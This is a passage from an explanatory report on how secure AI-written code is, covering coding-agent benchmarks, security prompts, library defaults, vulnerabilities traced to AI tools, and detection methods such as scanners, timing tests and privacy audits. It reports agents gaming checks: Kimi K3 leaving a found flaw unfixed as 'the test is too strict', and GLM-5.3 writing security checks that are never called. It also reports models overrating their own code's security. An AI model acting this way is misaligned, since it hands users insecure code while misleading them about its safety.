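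Santos de Moura and colleagues left out Claude because an earlier study by Cannavale and colleagues had already tested four versions of Claude Sonnet on the same benchmark. In that study, Claude's gap also narrowed significantly but did not close. CWEval is older than most of the models tested, so its tasks may have been in the newer models' training data, which would inflate their scores.

### Agents working on real projects

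The gap is much larger when agents work on code where human programmers have already made a mistake. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) collected 150 vulnerabilities from real projects and removed the faulty code at three scales (the function, the whole file, or a large part of the project), which gave 450 tasks. The agents received a description of what the missing code should do that didn't mention security. Hidden tests then checked whether the code worked and whether it was secure.

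Six agents passed the functional tests on 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks. Claude Fable 5 wrote code that was both working and secure on 25.1% of the tasks, the highest rate, and the other five did so on 16.4% to 24.7%. GPT-5.6 Sol's results imply a gap of 0.64, about five times its gap on CWEval.

The choice of tasks explains much of the difference. Wu and colleagues deliberately favoured vulnerabilities whose fixes changed many lines in large projects. Their 25% measures how often the best agent avoided a mistake that someone else had made in the same place, so it doesn't estimate how much agent-written code is secure overall.

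In one of the tasks, Kimi K3 had to rebuild a service that imports archives of settings in YAML, a text format. Kimi K3 used the YAML library's default loader, which lets whoever uploads a file create objects of their choice inside the program. It wrote 27 checks, found and fixed a bug with corrupt archives, and ended with 33 checks. The code passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the same library's safe loader and passed all the tests.

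The share of the agents' programs that were both working and secure stayed level or rose between the smallest tasks and the largest, in which agents wrote more of the project. Wu and colleagues suggest that an agent filling a gap in existing code tends to reproduce the vulnerable design around it, while one writing a whole module can choose its own checks.

*DUALGAUGE* (Patir, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gave agents only 307 plain-language descriptions, with no existing code. The table shows the percentage of tasks on which each agent's program passed both the functional and security tests.

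| Agent | Model | Python | C++ | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 24.3 | 8.9 | 13.5 |
| OpenHands | GPT-5.4 | 9.5 | 5.0 | 4.6 |
| Claude Code | Opus 4.7 | 4.9 | 1.6 | 2.0 |

Much of this is functional failure. Claude Code's programs passed the functional tests on only 21.7% of the Python tasks. When Patir and colleagues examined 15 functional failures from the whole study, 14 came from a mismatch in the form of the program or its output, which the task descriptions had not specified. Claude Code's 17-point gap in Python is smaller than Codex's 22-point gap because fewer of its programs worked.

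Codex and OpenHands ran on the same model, so the software around a model matters. OpenHands used more than half of its actions for routine tasks such as listing directories and looking for instruction files, although the workspace was empty. Patir and colleagues warn that agents may do better in a real project, where they have existing tests and code to work with.

Results for newer models come mainly from Veracode, a security company that regularly tests models on coding tasks. *AI-Generated Code Is Still Insecure (and Getting Faster)* (Trent, 2026) gives the average pass rate in Veracode's 2026 report as 56%, compared with 55% a year earlier. The best model, GPT-5.5, reached 68%. By late October, Claude and GPT-6 were at the top of the ranking, according to *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks* (Fadilpašić, 2026). The average can stay flat while the best models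 improve, so the 56% is a poor guide to how the best models perform.

### Where the totals overlap with silent losses

Most of the failures in these totals are injection (input that a program mistakenly runs as a command), unsafe file paths, memory errors and missing access checks. None of Wu and colleagues' eight families of weakness deals specifically with random numbers, timing or privacy noise, so the figures in earlier sections are more direct evidence on those.

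Information exposure is the vulnerability type closest to a loss of privacy. In these tasks, the program has to withhold certain data, though the description doesn't say so. Six agents attempted tasks based on eight such vulnerabilities at three scales, and only one of the 144 attempts produced code that both worked and was secure. For memory safety, 34.3% of attempts did. Wu and colleagues' explanation is that a careful programmer checks memory bounds anyway, whereas nothing in the code shows which data should stay private. Eight vulnerabilities are a small sample, but all six agents did badly on them.

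In *The Security Gap in AI-Generated Code* (Flood, 2026), a report for the security firm IOActive, automated detectors judged 70.2% of 756 samples in the "insecure crypto" category vulnerable. Flood does not break the figure down, and weak ciphers and hash functions could account for most of it, so it can't be used as a rate for predictable tokens or leaking comparisons.

### Newer and larger models

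Upgrading to newer models has helped over the long run, but a single upgrade can make security worse. GPT-5's gap on CWEval was about 0.10, slightly narrower than its successor GPT-5.6 Sol's. The cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna was less secure than GPT-5 mini on most of the 16 weaknesses that Santos de Moura and colleagues examined most closely.

One of these steps backwards is a change of method. The task was to write a function that searches a text for a pattern supplied by the caller. Earlier flagship models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek used a plain text search, while the newest ones treat the pattern as a regular expression, which is written in a small language for describing text. Ordinary tests would miss the change because both methods find the same matches for a simple word. But an attacker can write a regular expression that takes an enormous time to evaluate, and the newer functions let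 the attacker supply both the expression and the text.

A model's size is a poor guide to the security of its code. Santos de Moura and colleagues made 22 comparisons between a flagship model and its smaller sibling, looking at the gap between how often each model's code worked and how often it was also secure. The gaps did not differ significantly in 13 comparisons, and the smaller model had the wider gap in eight of the other nine. The exception was Gemini 3.7 Flash, whose gap was narrower than that of Gemini 3.1 Pro. Functional scores do not always reveal a smaller model's weaker security. DeepSeek V4 Flash, for example, wrote nearly as many working programs as DeepSeek V4 Pro but fewer secure ones.

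Patir and colleagues compared 42 model configurations in Python and found that none of model size, extended thinking or specialisation in code reliably increased the share of programs that were both correct and secure. Trent reports that in Veracode's tests, models that reason before answering passed 56% of the time, while other models passed 51% of the time.

Working longer on a task didn't reliably help either. Claude Fable 5 took the fewest steps of Wu and colleagues' six agents and secured the most tasks, while Qwen3.8-Max, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 took about twice as many. (GPT-5.6 Sol ran in different software that counts steps differently.)

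Whether a model writes secure code also depends partly on chance. Flood ran the same requests five times at a temperature of 1.0. On 13.8% of the tests, a model got full marks for security in one run and none in another.

### Asking for secure code

Wu and colleagues repeated all 450 tasks with four of the agents after adding one sentence asking for an implementation that was also secure and free of plausible vulnerabilities. The table gives percentages of all tasks, with the gap shown in the last two columns.

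| Agent's model | Working and secure, no reminder | Working and secure, reminder | Working but insecure, no reminder | Working but insecure, reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.7 | 46.2 | 64.4 | 41.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 21.3 | 38.2 | 65.8 | 49.4 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 22.0 | 37.6 | 67.3 | 54.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 18.0 | 19.1 | 55.6 | 51.3 |

The one-sentence security reminder nearly doubled GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate while barely reducing the number of working programs, but more than half of the tasks still ended without working, secure code. The reminder hardly helped with information exposure. An agent asked for security can validate its input more strictly, but it still has to work out which data a stranger shouldn't see.

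IOActive's results look quite different. Flood tested nine models with six levels of security advice and scored each program from 0 (vulnerable) to 2 (secure). Adding only "write secure code" lowered the scores of seven models by 1.0 to 6.4 percentage points, including all five that ran locally. It raised the scores of both Claude models, Opus 4.6 by 5.8 points and Sonnet 4.5 by 3.8. Showing the models examples of secure and insecure code worked better: both OpenAI models gained, GPT-4 by 2.2 points and GPT-4o Mini by 4.9, but three of the five local models still scored lower than with no advice.

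These differences are only a few points, and there are good reasons not to rely on them. Flood's detectors inspect code without running it, and the score does not measure whether the program works. StarCoder2 and CodeLlama, two small open models, score higher than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, perhaps because a program that leaves out a feature gives the detectors less to flag. Such detectors can also miss many weaknesses. Santos de Moura and colleagues cite a test on Copilot's code in which an automated scanner found the expected weakness in 18% of samples and human reviewers found it in 74%.

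The IOActive report's figures are also inconsistent. In different places, it gives the average score as 58.9%, 58.1% and 59.8%, the share of fully vulnerable samples as 31.6% and 34.3%, and the share of Python code that is vulnerable as 60.5%, 43.4% and 33.7%.

Both results may still hold for the models tested. Wu and colleagues used models from 2026, while most of IOActive's nine are older or much smaller. The experiment on Java security functions described earlier fits this pattern, since a short instruction helped GPT-5.5 much more than the older Llama 3.3. A reminder seems well worth adding for a strong current model, but with a small local model it may do nothing or even make the code less secure.

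### Libraries that make the secure choice for the programmer

The library a program uses can matter more than the model that wrote it. Web services often give a logged-in user a signed token and check its signature on later requests to catch forgeries. Santos de Moura and colleagues tested 32 models on a task of this kind and pooled the results. Among the programs that worked, 73% in Go and 71% in C failed the security test, compared with only 4% in Python.

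The insecure programs that were inspected did check the signature with the secret key, but they let the token determine which variant of the signing method to use instead of fixing one. Nearly every Python program contained the setting `algorithms=["HS256"]`, because the Python library won't decode a token unless the programmer names an algorithm.

This failure is less serious than it sounds because all the variants those programs accepted depend on the same secret key, so an attacker without the key still couldn't forge a signature. The result is better evidence about how models choose settings than about how many services attackers could break into.

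Python did much worse than JavaScript when a task involved reading YAML files. Among working programs, 80% of the Python ones failed the security test, and none of the JavaScript ones did. The Python task supplied an import of an unsafe loader, and most programs used it. About one in five called `yaml.safe_load` instead, and all of those were secure. The JavaScript library loads files safely by default. Since Python did far better than JavaScript on signatures and far worse on YAML, the models' general ability in Python can't explain the difference.

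Both comparisons rest on very few tasks, because CWEval has only one or two for many weaknesses. But the explanation came from reading the programs, and it held for several families of models. It also suggests that tokens and timing are awkward cases because Python's `random` module and `==` both work without any setting that would make the programmer think about security.

### Why models leave guarantees out

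Many researchers blame the training data. *Insecure by design?* (Glas, Nirschl and colleagues, 2026) points out that models learn from public code that nobody has selected for security. Wu and colleagues' security experts found direct signs of this when they examined 120 failed attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced a project's published code from memory, including the vulnerability, and occasionally loosened a strict check in the process. Claude Fable 5 copied the published code word for word more often than any other model.

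Yet Claude Fable 5 also secured more tasks than any other model, so copying can't be the main reason some models do worse than others. Training data also contain good examples. In the 32-model study, GPT-5 secured more than half of its working programs against an attack on web headers. Nearly every other model failed against this attack, although the defence takes a single step.

Another explanation is that developers train models to pass tests. Wu and colleagues think this may be why agents do best on defences that are part of writing code well and worst on those that require thinking about an attacker. An error in handling memory can crash a program during a functional test, but a response that reveals too much data will not. The agents' behaviour fits this explanation. Kimi K3 sometimes found a security problem through its own tests but left it unfixed because "the test is too strict".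 GLM-5.3 wrote security checks that the program never called.

This is plausible but unproven, because none of these studies compared two copies of a model that differed only in whether training rewarded security. Santos de Moura and colleagues cite SafeCoder, a method that raised the share of secure programs without loss of function by training models on examples of secure code. That result suggests a possible remedy but doesn't show what caused the problem.

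Part of the gap arose because the requests didn't mention security. When Wu and colleagues added a security reminder, the gap shrank by about 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 25% for GLM-5.3, 19% for Qwen3.8-Max and 8% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. A more specific request might have reduced it further, but most of the gap remained even with the reminder.

Patir and colleagues found that models often include a defence but leave it incomplete. In nine of ten input-control failures they examined, the program had a check, such as a length limit or a list of forbidden words, but the attack got past it. They conclude that the models have learned about security but apply it unevenly. The privacy results in the previous section suggest the same, at least for common methods. An incomplete check may also be harder for a reviewer to notice than a missing one.

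The evidence favours a mixture of these causes. A measurable part of the problem comes from requests that don't mention security, and a library's defaults can almost entirely determine whether a particular mistake occurs. It is still unknown how much of the rest comes from training examples and how much from rewards for passing tests.

### Whether models know that their code is insecure

A model can't warn the user about a missing guarantee unless it detects that something is missing. Siddiq and colleagues measured this by asking models to estimate, for each program the models had written, the probability that it was secure. Such estimates are well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the programs that a model rates at 80% are secure.

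Siddiq and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Next on 36,000 short Python programs, and all three models were overconfident. About 14% of GPT-4o-mini's programs were secure, while its average estimate was around 60%. The set-up exaggerates the error, though, because the researchers told the models to assume that each program passed its functional tests, but counted every program that failed those tests as insecure.

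The paper also reports "false trust", the share of all programs that were insecure even though the model rated them at 80% or higher. For the short programs, this share is about 17% to 38%, depending on the model, in one of the paper's tables and 9% to 17% in another.

The results are more worrying for larger projects, where the models had to repair a known vulnerability, given a description of it and the relevant files. In 70% to 83% of cases, the repair was wrong and the model was at least 80% confident in it. A team that reviewed only the repairs the model doubted would therefore miss most of the failures.

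These three models are small or old by current standards, and newer ones may judge their own code better. When Siddiq and colleagues asked the models to repair insecure programs, the models rarely succeeded if the repair required replacing an unsafe function with a different one, which is the kind of repair needed to undo an insecure substitution.

### Whether users notice

People who use coding assistants also tend to trust the code too much. A 2023 study by Perry and colleagues found that developers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more confident that it was secure. Developers interviewed by Klemmer and colleagues, in a study published in 2024, were sure they could catch flaws in an assistant's suggestions, but according to Glas and colleagues, their performance did not match that confidence.

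Both studies predate current agents, so they can't show how often people now accept insecure code. Better models could make users more careless, because people have less reason to inspect code that always runs. Novices are especially at risk because they often judge code by whether it works and, like the novices in the privacy experiments described earlier, many don't know what else to check.

### Vulnerabilities traced to AI tools

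Benchmarks can't measure how much insecure AI-written code people release. Georgia Tech's SSLab tries to find out by working backwards from published vulnerabilities. By 24 March 2026, its *Vibe Security Radar* had scanned 46,831 security notices and linked 78 vulnerabilities to AI coding tools, 43 of them of high or critical severity.

The researchers start with the change that fixed a vulnerability and trace the project's history back to the change that introduced it. They then check that earlier change for signs of an AI tool, such as a note naming Claude as co-author or a coding agent's email address. Finally, they use a language model to judge whether the change caused the vulnerability. According to Vibe Security Radar, this model is lightweight and may misjudge borderline cases.

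The count is certainly too low, because many developers remove these signs or use tools that leave none. Hanqing Zhao, one of the researchers, gave the program OpenClaw as an example in The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*. AI tools appear to have written much of OpenClaw, which has more than 300 security notices, but the researchers could confirm AI involvement in only about 20 of them. Zhao estimated the true total at five to ten times the number detected. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) also found that searching for only one kind of sign can undercount an agent's changes by a factor of up to about 30.

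The researchers could trace a published fix for only 24% of the scanned notices. The 78 cases are about 0.7% of the notices with a traceable fix, but that isn't an estimate of AI's share, because the other 99.3% include an unknown amount of AI-written code.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* reports that the monthly count rose from six in January 2026 to 15 in February and at least 35 in March. More people were using these tools, so the rise doesn't show that the code became less secure. Comparing AI with human programmers would require the number of vulnerabilities per line written by each, which is hard to calculate because signs of AI authorship are missing.

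The Radar also probably misses many silent losses of this kind, because it counts a vulnerability only after someone has found, published and repaired it. Coldcard's weak keys, for example, went unnoticed for years. If an agent wrote a predictable token generator in 2026, it may not appear in the count for a long time.

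## How a missing guarantee can be detected or prevented

Developers can check whether a program has lost a guarantee by analyzing its code with a tool, measuring how long it runs, or attacking it themselves. Any of these can expose a loss, but finding no problem doesn't show that the guarantee holds for every run. Showing that requires a proof, and some libraries do part of the proving for the programmer.

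### Scanning the source code

A scanner reads a program without running it and checks it against a list of rules. Some rules only look for risky function calls. The scanner CodeQL also follows values through the program. Its rule for random numbers in JavaScript starts at calls to ordinary generators, tracks each result, and raises an alert if the result reaches a security-sensitive use. GitHub gives an example much like this one:

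```javascript
function insecurePassword() {
    var suffix = Math.random();
    var password = "myPassword" + suffix;
    return password;
}
```

The random number becomes part of a string, and the string becomes a password, so the scanner can report the whole path.

Tracing a value through the code is easier for a scanner than inferring what the value is for, because the variable's name may be almost the only clue. The scanner can therefore miss a reset token that the code calls an ID, and it could raise a false alarm about a board game that puts a `token` on a random square.

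The other two losses in the reset service are even harder for a scanner to detect. To catch the altered `check_token`, it would have to identify which of a program's many `==` comparisons involve a secret. The altered `weekly_count` contains only `return len(active_users)`, a normal line of Python. *SPLASH* (2026) explains that scanners are good at flagging dangerous code, but a missing check often leaves no pattern for a rule to match.

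The previous section's figures for Copilot's code come from *SecurityEval Dataset* (Siddiq and Santos, 2022), in which the CodeQL scanner found weaknesses in 18% of the samples and manual review found them in 74%. Bandit, a free scanner for Python, found them in only 11%. The comparison puts the scanners at a disadvantage, because the 130 prompts covered 75 types of weakness and an alert counted only if it named the type expected for that prompt.

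Newer results for scanners are better but still poor. *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) reports a manual review of 1,080 programs written by GPT-4o, which found that 39% had the weakness being checked for. CodeQL found 34% of the vulnerable programs, and Semgrep, another common scanner, found 54%. Nearly half of Semgrep's alerts were false. Semgrep was wrong about more than a third of the programs, but its false alarms and misses almost cancelled out, so it rated 60% of the programs secure, close to the human reviewers' 61%.

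The share of insecure programs that scanners flag depends heavily on the test programs. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026), Semgrep and Bandit flagged at most 5.6% of the working but insecure programs on one benchmark. On another, whose designers had picked tasks that trigger scanners, the two tools flagged 80% to 94% of the insecure programs, but also most of the secure ones. *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026) found only three disagreements between CodeQL and hand inspection in 40 programs, using queries for specific weaknesses that people had already checked by hand. Scanners may be fairly reliable when someone has matched the rules to the code.

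Combining scanners helps because they miss different vulnerabilities. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (2025), each of three scanners missed vulnerabilities in 12 to 19 of 44 hand-checked samples.

In *Beyond Static Guarantees*, Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026) ran two scanners, Bandit and Semgrep, on 1,355 Python programs, mostly from collections of deliberately risky code. The scanners produced no alert for 654 of them. A small language model, GPT-5.4 nano, then searched those 654 programs for weaknesses and wrote and ran an attack for each suspected weakness. It reported 15 cases of a cryptographically weak random number generator and classified all 15 of its attacks on them as successful.

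That perfect score is less impressive than it looks because the same model raised the suspicion and judged the attack. Pourleyli and colleagues also point out that the attack often only had to show that the generator was not secure. It is harder to determine whether the program needed a secure one. The model took almost 29 hours and 96 million tokens to check the whole collection, while the scanners took 77 seconds. Language models can use comments and surrounding code to work out a value's purpose, which a fixed rule can't do, but they also raise many false alarms. In *Secure Coding with AI* (2025), they reported more problems than the scanners in every file, but tended to include some that did not exist.

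### Giving the alerts to the model

A developer can also feed a scanner's alerts back to the model while it writes code. Lunghi and colleagues ran Semgrep after every line. When Semgrep raised an alert, their program deleted the flagged line and everything after it, added the alert and some advice to the prompt, and let the model continue.

On the tasks designed to trigger scanners, this method raised DeepSeek-V4.1-flash's share of working and secure programs from 52.5% to 64.4% and required 1.7 times as much output. Asking the model to criticise and revise its own code without a scanner did nearly as well, at 63.5%, but required 18 times as much output. The scanner-based method did not significantly help two older Qwen models, which often broke the program when a repair required restructuring it.

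The models also obeyed alerts they should have ignored. One set of tasks required a web server to accept outside connections, a setting that Semgrep flags. The models removed the setting in 79 of 83 cases, although the prompt told them to put the task first.

Reducing scanner alerts did not reliably make code safer. On the scanner-friendly tasks, scanner-guided methods significantly increased the share of working programs without alerts in all 12 comparisons, but independent checks confirmed a significant security gain in only two. An agent that stops once the scanner reports no alerts can therefore leave the guarantee missing, as can one that stops once the tests pass.

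### Measuring running time

A developer can test `check_token` for a timing leak by running it many times on two classes of input that should take equally long, such as guesses with a wrong first character and guesses that are wrong only in the last character. The developer then checks whether the times for the two classes differ more than they would by chance.

Many tools answer this by comparing averages, so they can miss a leak that changes the spread of the times but not the average. SILENT, the method that Dunsche and colleagues developed, compares quantiles instead. The 10% quantile, for example, is the time within which the fastest 10% of runs finish. If qₖ(X) and qₖ(Y) are the k-th quantiles of the two classes, SILENT reports a leak when it has good evidence that

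max |qₖ(X) − qₖ(Y)| > Δ,

where the maximum is over all the quantiles tested. The developer chooses Δ, the largest difference that they consider harmless.

Such a test can report a leak that doesn't exist or miss a real one. Given enough measurements, SILENT limits the rate of false alarms to a figure set in advance, such as 10%. It estimates how much the quantiles vary by chance by repeatedly resampling blocks of consecutive measurements. It uses blocks because each measurement can affect the next, for example by leaving data in the processor's cache. An earlier tool that ignored this effect reported a leak in the encryption library mbedTLS that nobody could find in the code. SILENT found no leak in the same data.

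The rate of missed leaks has no such limit. It falls as the developer takes more measurements, but it also depends on the size of the leak and on Δ. Dunsche and colleagues showed this with KyberSlash, a leak of about 20 clock cycles in an older version of the Kyber encryption method. With Δ at 5 cycles and 1,826 measurements, SILENT found the leak in 92% of trials. With 785 measurements, which the tool had estimated would be enough for 90%, it found the leak in 69%. With Δ at 40 cycles, it reported a leak 11% of the time, about the false alarm rate it was set to allow.

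A pass therefore means the test detected no leak larger than Δ between these two classes, on this machine, with this many measurements. Suppose the developer had compared guesses with a wrong first character against guesses with only the first character right. On a processor that compares eight bytes at a time, both kinds of guess take the same time, so the altered `check_token` would pass even though it still runs longer once the first eight characters are right.

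Noise makes the test harder to run from a distance. Dunsche and colleagues built a login page that leaked whether a username existed. Over a local network, they needed about 1,200 measurements to detect the leak. Over a longer connection, they needed about 7,000, nearly four times the tool's estimate. From another continent, the first 10,000 measurements were too noisy to produce an estimate.

### Comparing the instructions that ran

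A tool can avoid timing noise by examining which instructions the processor executed instead of how long they took. *DALC-CT* (Njungle, Kayang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that runs a compiled function with different secrets, sorts the executed instructions into 13 types and compares the counts. The early-exit `equal` function would fail this test because its loop ends after one round if the first byte is wrong, but after sixteen if only the last byte is wrong. Since the tool examines the compiled program, it can also catch a branch that the compiler added.

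Equal counts are still not proof, because the tool tries only a sample of secrets and ignores the order of the instructions and the memory addresses they use. A program that looks up `table[secret]` executes the same instructions for every secret, but the lookup may be faster when that part of the table is already in the cache. Njungle and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not directly capture cache effects.

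*Binsec/Rel*, the tool used to test memory wipes, represents the secret by a symbol instead of a particular value and checks whether any two secrets could lead to different branches or memory accesses. This covers many inputs at once, but the result applies to a model of the machine, and real processors sometimes behave in ways the model leaves out. Dunsche and colleagues therefore recommend measuring running time even after other checks have passed.

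Few developers seem to do any of this. In a survey that Dunsche and colleagues cite, more than 60% of participants used no tool to check for timing leaks, and many blamed the tools' poor usability or lack of maintenance.

### Attacking a privacy claim

To test a claim of differential privacy, an auditor plays a guessing game against the program:

1. The auditor picks two neighbouring datasets, such as 100 active users and the same users plus one more.
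2. A coin toss decides which dataset the program runs on.
3. The auditor sees the output and guesses whether the extra person was in the data.
4. After many rounds, the auditor counts two kinds of error. A false positive is a guess that the person was present when they were absent, and a false negative is the opposite.

Let a be the false-positive rate and b the false-negative rate. The outputs that make the auditor guess "present" occur with probability 1 − b when the person is in the data and a when they are not. If the program is private with parameters ε and δ, the definition requires

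1 − b ≤ exp(ε) · a + δ.

Solving for ε gives ε ≥ ln((1 − b − δ)/a). Swapping the two datasets gives a second bound, ε ≥ ln((1 − a − δ)/b). The measured ε is the larger of the two, or zero if both are negative.

An auditor might make few errors by luck, so Annamalai and colleagues replace the observed error rates with upper limits at 95% confidence. Suppose those limits are 1% for false positives and 50% for false negatives, with δ at 0.00001. The first lower bound on ε is ln(0.49999/0.01), or about 3.9, and the second is about 0.7. The larger one applies, so the real ε is at least 3.9, which refutes a claim of ε = 1. If ε were 1, an auditor with 1% false positives could have detected the person at most 2.7% of the time, but this one did so at least half the time.

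The number of rounds limits how large an ε the auditor can measure. The altered `weekly_count` publishes the exact figure, so its real ε is infinite, and an auditor who guesses "present" whenever the figure is 101 or more is never wrong. But after 1,000 rounds on each dataset without an error, the true error rates could still be as high as about 0.3%, so the measured ε is only 5.8. Measuring an ε of 10 would take about 66,000 error-free rounds on each dataset.

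Running many rounds of an audit is easy for a function that counts users, but with a machine-learning model, a single round can mean training the model from scratch. Annamalai and colleagues collected a million observations for each model they audited. This took between 5.7 and 38.8 hours on a cluster with four powerful graphics processors, even though the models were small. In their simplified simulations, they used up to a billion observations.

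A high measured ε can disprove a privacy claim, but a low one doesn't confirm it, because the attack may have been weak. Suppose the auditor of the exact `weekly_count` had guessed "present" only for figures of 102 or more. Neither dataset produces such a figure, so the measured ε would be zero even though the program provides no privacy. Yet 102 is the better cut-off when the program adds noise for ε = 1. With unlimited rounds, it would give a measured ε of exactly 1, compared with 0.83 for a cut-off of 101. The best attack depends on the fault, which the auditor doesn't know in advance.

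Auditors often try every cut-off and report the highest result. Annamalai and colleagues also do this, but they note that choosing the cut-off from separate data is the easiest way to keep the bound strictly valid.

The choice of datasets matters as well, as the covariance fault in SmartNoise showed, and record-and-replay testing depends on it too.

### Interfaces with safe defaults

Developers can prevent some losses by making the obvious line of code the safe one, as the Python signature library in the previous section did. The same idea works for comparing tokens:

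```python
class ResetToken:
    def __init__(self, value):
        self._value = value

    def __eq__(self, other):
        return secrets.compare_digest(self._value, other._value)
```

If someone now simplifies `check_token` to `submitted == stored`, the program still compares the tokens in constant time. This protection works only while the tokens stay inside the class, so every part of the service that handles tokens has to use the class.

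A team can forbid Python's `random` module in the folder that holds its account code. A scanner can enforce this rule without determining what each random value is for, because the rule covers the whole folder. The rule will also reject harmless uses, such as picking a random tip to show on the login page, and the team will have to move that code to another folder.

### Libraries that track sensitivity

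Some privacy libraries calculate how each step affects sensitivity, so the programmer doesn't have to. OpenDP divides a program into transformations, which prepare the data, and measurements, which add the noise. Each transformation has a rule that bounds how much its output can change when its input changes by a given amount, and each measurement has a rule that converts that bound into an ε.

A library that chains these rules would account for the doubling in the faulty `weekly_credits` function and report ε = 2 instead of the promised 1. Tumult Analytics has a similar design but looks more like the tools data analysts already use.

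These libraries still rely on information from the analyst. If `active_users` has one entry for each login, the analyst has to state how many entries one person can have, because the library can't determine this from the list. The library also can't track data through ordinary Python code, so a team with an existing pipeline has to rebuild the relevant part with the library's operations. Desfontaines observed that when a feature is missing, language models often write everything from scratch instead.

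Strict libraries can be hard to learn. In *I inherently just trust that it works*, Song, Sarathy and colleagues (2024) interviewed five developers of privacy libraries and studied 17 data analysts using OpenDP and Diffprivlib, which imitates familiar data-science tools. With both libraries, users still understood differential privacy less well than the developers did, especially users with little experience. Song and colleagues recommend error messages that explain privacy violations better. Clearer messages might also help coding agents, which read them and try again.

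It is unclear how much these libraries would improve AI-written code, because GPT-4o's fifteen failed programs came from an experiment that excluded ready-made libraries. A library that tracks sensitivity and the total ε should have caught the two most common mistakes in those programs, but only if GPT-4o had used it correctly.

### Machine-checked proofs

Unlike a test, a proof can cover every run of a program, and a computer can check each of its steps. But the proof covers only what it describes. One cryptographic library had a formal proof that its source code was free of timing leaks, but the compiler introduced one into the compiled code.

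Ganz and colleagues tried to close that gap by adding their automatic removal of timing leaks, described earlier, to CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness. Part of their addition also has such a proof.

In a test on an electronic door opener that decrypts its commands, the change reduced the standard deviation of the decryption time from 78.8 clock cycles to 19.3. Under the simplest model of the processor, decryption took between 64,100 and 105,600 cycles before the change and always took 200,100 afterwards, so the worst-case time roughly doubled.

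The compiler worked as intended, and only statistical tests on the real device revealed the remaining signs of a leak, probably from the cache. Ganz and colleagues eliminated these signs by changing the program's table lookups so that each one accesses the whole table.

Writing a proof can also uncover faults, as it did with the rounding and overflow errors in privacy libraries.

### Changing what the model writes

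People who run a model on their own computers can change its internal activity as it writes code. For *Many Repairs, One Direction*, Lu and colleagues made 48,000 pairs of programs that differ in one choice, such as whether to use a secure or an ordinary random number generator. They subtracted the model's internal activity on the insecure program from its activity on the secure one, and extracted a pattern common to many pairs. Adding this pattern while the model wrote new code raised the share of secure programs by 5 to 15 percentage points in five small models. These figures combine ten kinds of mistake, including weak ciphers and hash functions, so they don't show how much the choice of random number generator improved.

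Everyone else can write a better request. The one-sentence security reminder in the previous section helped some models, but a more useful request names the guarantee, the adversary and a test that can fail:

> Write `weekly_count` with ε = 0.5, where neighbouring datasets differ by one added or removed user. Assume the reader knows all the other users. Add a test that runs it 100,000 times on 100 users and 100,000 times on 101 users, guesses "101" when the result is 101 or more, and fails if the measured ε exceeds 0.5.

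The test is important even when a request states both ε and the meaning of neighbours, because GPT-4o's fifteen failures came from such requests. If the agent left the noise out, the test would measure an ε of about 10, and if the agent halved the noise, it would measure about 0.8. Both versions would fail, while a correct one would almost always pass. A person should still read the test, because an agent that misunderstands the guarantee can write the same mistake into both the program and its test.

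No such test exists for `issue_token`, because predictable tokens look the same as secure ones. Instead, the person requesting the code can specify that an attacker may have read a hundred tokens issued to them, and ask for a check that the code takes its randomness only from the `secrets` module.
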